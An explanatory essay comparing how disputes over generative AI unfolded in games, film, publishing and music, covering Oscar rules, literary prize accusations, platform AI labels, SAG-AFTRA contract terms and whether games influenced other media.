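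The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences tightened its rules on 1 May 2026 in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026). Only roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" are now eligible for acting awards, and only human-authored screenplays for writing awards. The Academy can ask filmmakers for details of their AI use. Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, point out that the Academy hasn't banned AI from films. A film could still win Best Picture with one AI-generated newspaper in the background, the same mistake that cost *Expedition 33* two prizes.

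### Prize disputes in publishing

Publishing had a prize dispute almost two years before games did. In January 2024 the Japanese novelist Rie Qudan won the Akutagawa Prize, then said that about 5% of the winning novel, which features an AI, was sentences taken directly from ChatGPT. Qudan kept the prize. In November 2025, a month before the Indie Game Awards withdrew their prizes, New Zealand's Ockham book awards ruled out two books because their covers used AI images. The organisers had introduced the rule that August, after the covers had been designed, and the authors hadn't used AI to write the books.

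The largest literary dispute so far began in May 2026, after the magazine Granta published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, as it had since 2012. Readers accused the Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", of being AI-generated. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that someone then ran all the winning stories since 2012 through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged Nazir's story and two others as at least partly AI-generated. Granta has stopped publishing the winners.

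The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month investigating. It interviewed the regional winners about their work and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, according to its director-general's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026). It didn't run the stories through a detector, partly because the writers hadn't agreed to this and partly because a detector can't settle whether AI wrote a story. It concluded that AI had not written the winning stories. On 30 June Nazir won the overall prize, according to Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026).

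The foundation was right to be careful with detectors. The prize had more than 7,800 entries, so a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of human-written stories would have accused about 78 innocent writers. Kejera adds that detectors are biased against people who write non-standard English, a particular problem for a prize open to the whole Commonwealth. A similar accusation followed the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that the winner, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, was cleared.

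Game players who suspect AI art can often point to a visible error, such as a garbled newspaper or a hand with six fingers. A suspicious paragraph has no equivalent flaw, so drafts were the best evidence available to the Commonwealth Foundation. Studios accused of using AI art can similarly publish an artist's sketches and layered image files.

### Labels and floods of submissions

Publishers received large amounts of unwanted AI work before game stores did. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to submissions on 20 February 2023 after receiving about 500 AI-written stories in less than three weeks, compared with about 700 genuine ones. It reopened the next month. That September, Amazon limited authors to three new books a day on its self-publishing service and required them to disclose AI-generated content to the company, but it didn't pass this information on to readers.

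In January 2024, Steam introduced a label that tells buyers about the use of AI in games. Deezer, a French music streaming service, began labelling AI-generated music 17 months later. Deezer uses its own detection software, while Valve relies mainly on what developers declare. Deezer also keeps wholly AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, because much of the listening to them came from bots that people used to collect royalties fraudulently. This reason has little relevance to games, where buyers pay once and fake players don't generate royalties.

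Film has no shared AI label, though the horror film *Heretic* (2024) ended with a notice that its makers hadn't used generative AI. In January 2025, the Authors Guild introduced a voluntary "Human Authored" mark to show readers that a book was written without AI.

The Japanese illustration site pixiv introduced a label for AI content in October 2022, and TikTok did so in September 2023, both before Steam. Games were early compared with film, music and books, but illustrators faced the problem first.

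### Disputes over released works

In July 2021 the documentary *Roadrunner*, about the chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain, used AI to recreate his voice for a few lines he had written but never recorded. The director, Morgan Neville, mentioned this in interviews, and critics asked whether it was ethical to do this to a dead man's voice without telling the audience. The use was small, but it raised the same issues of consent and disclosure as later cases in games.

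Image generators became widely available in the summer of 2022. That December, players learned that the comedy shooter *High on Life* contained posters made with Midjourney. The same month, artists criticised *Alice and Sparkle*, a children's book that the designer Ammaar Reshi had made in a weekend with ChatGPT and Midjourney. The two disputes happened within days of each other, so neither can have caused the other.

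Music had its first big case in April 2023, when an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that imitated the voices of Drake and the Weeknd. Streaming services removed it within days. Two months later Marvel's television series *Secret Invasion* opened with AI-generated titles, while Hollywood's writers were on strike.

Academic work hasn't settled the order either. In a 2025 paper, Hemraj, of the University of Westminster, compared AI projects in several media, including two from 2023. *The Frost* is a short film whose makers produced all the pictures with the image generator DALL-E 2. *Angry Pumpkins* is an imitation of *Angry Birds* that Javi Lopez made in 10–12 hours with 400–500 prompts, without writing any of its 600 lines of code. The paper shows people in film and games trying the same things at about the same time, but it doesn't test which medium moved first.

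### How many people use it

The figures for current use are hard to compare. In May 2025 the book promotion service BookBub surveyed more than 1,200 authors and found that about 45% used generative AI, compared with 36% of respondents to GDC's survey that year. BookBub's authors are often self-published, so they probably resemble indie developers more than staff writers at a large studio. If the two surveys are at all comparable, these authors are also more likely than indie developers to use AI.

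On Steam, 26.4% of the games released in October 2025 disclosed some use of AI. In November 2025, Deezer reported that 34% of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated. These percentages understate the gap, because Steam's figure includes games with a single AI picture, while Deezer's covers only wholly generated music. An AI song takes a minute to make and anyone can upload it through a distributor, while a game also has to work as software.

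No published figure for film is comparable to these. Binns and Thomas say in their title that most mainstream films already use AI, but their claim covers more than generative AI. Visual effects artists used machine learning before image generators existed.

### A shared union

Even if games moved first, they may not have influenced other media. To show that they did, someone would have to find a decision that would have been different without them. Evidence might include a negotiator naming a game contract as the model for a clause, or a rule copying an unusual phrase from the games industry.

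SAG-AFTRA is the most promising place to look for influence from games, because it represents performers in film, television and games, and Crabtree-Ireland was its chief negotiator in all of these talks. But its documents mostly show terms moving from film and animation to games. In a March 2025 chart, the union justified its demand to protect old recordings by calling such protection standard in its other agreements. Its proposal to use business records to identify performers came from the animation contract. Two months later, the union wrote that the rule on consent from a dead performer's estate mirrored its other contracts.

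The union hoped that games would influence other employers. After the Replica Studios deal in January 2024, Crabtree-Ireland and Elmaleh told members that its terms equalled or exceeded those of the new film and television contract "in every respect", and described agreements like it as a roadmap for winning the same protections elsewhere. Zeke Alton, a negotiator for the game actors, told Aftermath that failing to win protection in games "sets a precedent where no one can get protection".

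The strike clause is the best evidence that the hope of game actors' terms carrying over to film and television came true. In July 2025, game actors won the right to suspend consent for new AI material during a strike, TRT World reported, and the companies had accepted the principle that March. The 2026 film and television contract, negotiated by the same union, now forbids studios to replace strikers with their digital replicas, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement*.

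But the union had reason to want this clause whatever happened in games, since it had just been through a 118-day strike in Hollywood. Game companies can also keep using material they generated before a strike, while the summary of the film contract describes a general ban wherever the performer could have refused to work. Minutes of the 2026 talks or a negotiator's account could show where the idea came from.

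A second possible case concerns replicas that change owners. Under the union's 2024 contract for smaller-budget games, anyone who bought a bankrupt studio's assets needed the actor's consent to use a replica again. The 2026 film contract keeps the original producer responsible after a transfer, unless the union approves the new owner. The two contracts solve the same obvious problem differently, so the evidence that film copied games is weaker here.

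### Shared companies and staff

Some companies work in several media, but this shared ownership did not spread good terms quickly. Disney and Warner Bros. took part in the talks over both the film and game contracts, and Sony took part in the game talks through its studio Insomniac. After December 2023, these companies held out for another year and a half before offering game actors terms similar to those in the film contract.

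Tools may spread more easily than contract terms. Film and television crews also use Unreal Engine, and the crew of *The Mandalorian* used it in the first season to display landscapes on giant screens behind the actors. When Epic lets language models operate the engine, film crews will get the feature too. If they adopted it after game studios had shown that it worked, that would be evidence that games had influenced film, but it's too early for such evidence.

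Artists also move between games and film. In December 2022 they filled ArtStation, a portfolio site owned by Epic Games, with identical images protesting against AI pictures. Many of the site's users draw for both industries. The protest is good evidence that game and film artists were talking to each other, but asking which industry influenced the other makes little sense when the same people work in both.

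### Ro Khanna and Call of Duty

The shooter series *Call of Duty* had several AI disputes before a politician commented on one. In July 2024 Wired reported that its publisher, Activision, had sold an AI-generated cosmetic item in one of the games. That December, players of *Black Ops 6* noticed a zombie Santa Claus with six fingers on a loading screen. Activision added an AI disclosure to the game's Steam page two months later. It released *Black Ops 7* on 14 November 2025, and players soon found what looked like AI art on its calling cards, the banners beside players' names. Many imitated the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Activision replied that it used AI tools to support its teams and that people still led the creative work.

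Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, responded on X by calling for regulations to "prevent companies from using AI to eliminate jobs", according to Slashdot's *Do Gamers Hate AI?* He also wanted artists to have a say in how companies use AI and a share of the profits, and proposed a tax on mass displacement of workers.

The post shows that a dispute about a game can get a politician's attention, but not that the dispute changed Khanna's mind. Nothing in these proposals is specific to games. A bill or hearing that cited the case would be stronger evidence, but none seems to exist.

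There is much better evidence of this kind for music. When a group of US senators proposed the NO FAKES Act in October 2023 to protect people from unauthorised replicas, they cited "Heart on My Sleeve" as an example. Tennessee passed its ELVIS Act in March 2024 to protect musicians' voices. State laws have in turn affected games. SAG-AFTRA told members in 2025 that the requirement for a "reasonably specific description" of how a game company would use a replica came from recent state laws and the union's other contracts.

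### Press coverage

In the December 2025 column that Slashdot quotes, John Herrman of New York magazine wondered whether players' anger was "a bellwether or an outlier". He listed the calls to boycott *Arc Raiders*, the *Call of Duty* pictures and a *Postal* game that its publisher cancelled after fans spotted AI material in the trailer. He thought the number of incidents suggested that games were an early signal for the rest of entertainment.

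The number of incidents in games doesn't show whether games moved first, because there would also be many if players were simply angrier than other audiences or better at finding AI art. Better evidence would be disputes becoming more frequent in games and then, a year or two later, in other media. Audience surveys so far don't suggest that players are ahead, since Americans object least to AI in games.

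Coverage of AI in games could still influence people's views of AI in other media, even if trends in games don't predict trends elsewhere. A film executive who reads about *Expedition 33* may decide to keep AI out of a film's scenery. Researchers could test for this influence by counting how often articles about AI in film or music refer to games, or by asking viewers about AI in films after showing some of them a news story about AI in a game. No such study seems to have been published.

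### Copied rules

Deezer's label is the most likely case of copying from games, because Steam's label came first and both companies run large online services. But the companies detect AI differently and had different reasons for acting. If Deezer said it had studied Steam's rule, the case for copying would be stronger.

The Academy hasn't cited games in explaining its Oscar rules. It compared AI with sound, colour and computer graphics, all technologies from film's own history, in a statement reported in NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026). Its own Science and Technology Council recommended the 2025 wording. Under the 2026 rules, each award depends on whether a human did the work it is for, which is much closer to the Grammys' rule than to the Indie Game Awards' ban.

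### Other reasons for the same pattern

All four media got the same tools within a few months of each other. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion became public in mid-2022, and ChatGPT in November. Some disputes were bound to follow everywhere, and their order depended largely on timing within each industry. The Hollywood writers' contract expired on 1 May 2023 and the film actors' two months later, while the game actors kept extending theirs. The dispute over the Commonwealth prize could have come in 2024 if someone had run that year's winners through an AI detector.

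Disputes over generative AI are also easier to see in games than in other media. A game contains pictures, voices, music, text and code, so it can face nearly every objection to generative AI at once. Games are also software, so studios have an early reason to adopt coding agents. Studios patch games after release, which lets players compare the old art with the new. Buyers can read complaints in Steam reviews, and Valve is large enough to require a label on most PC games, whereas no single shop sells most films.

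Hollywood writers were able to negotiate rules on generative AI through their union, but few game developers have a union contract. Concept artists at game studios who object to AI have usually had to complain on social media, speak anonymously to a journalist or leave. This helps explain why games have had so many public disputes about AI but were late to get contracts. It also suggests that the disputes would become quieter if unions spread through the industry, even if developers liked AI no better.

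Players also have a grievance that film and music audiences mostly don't share. AI companies buy huge numbers of the kinds of chips gaming PCs need, and Herrman reported that the price of memory had soared. NYU Tandon's *Hardcore Gamers Nurtured Nvidia and the AI Boom* quotes Julian Togelius, a professor who studies AI and games, calling players' relationship with AI "an ongoing culture war". Hardware prices can't explain the disputes of 2022, but they may explain some of the anger since late 2025. If so, that anger should ease when memory gets cheaper, and people who only need a phone to listen to music have no such reason to become as angry.
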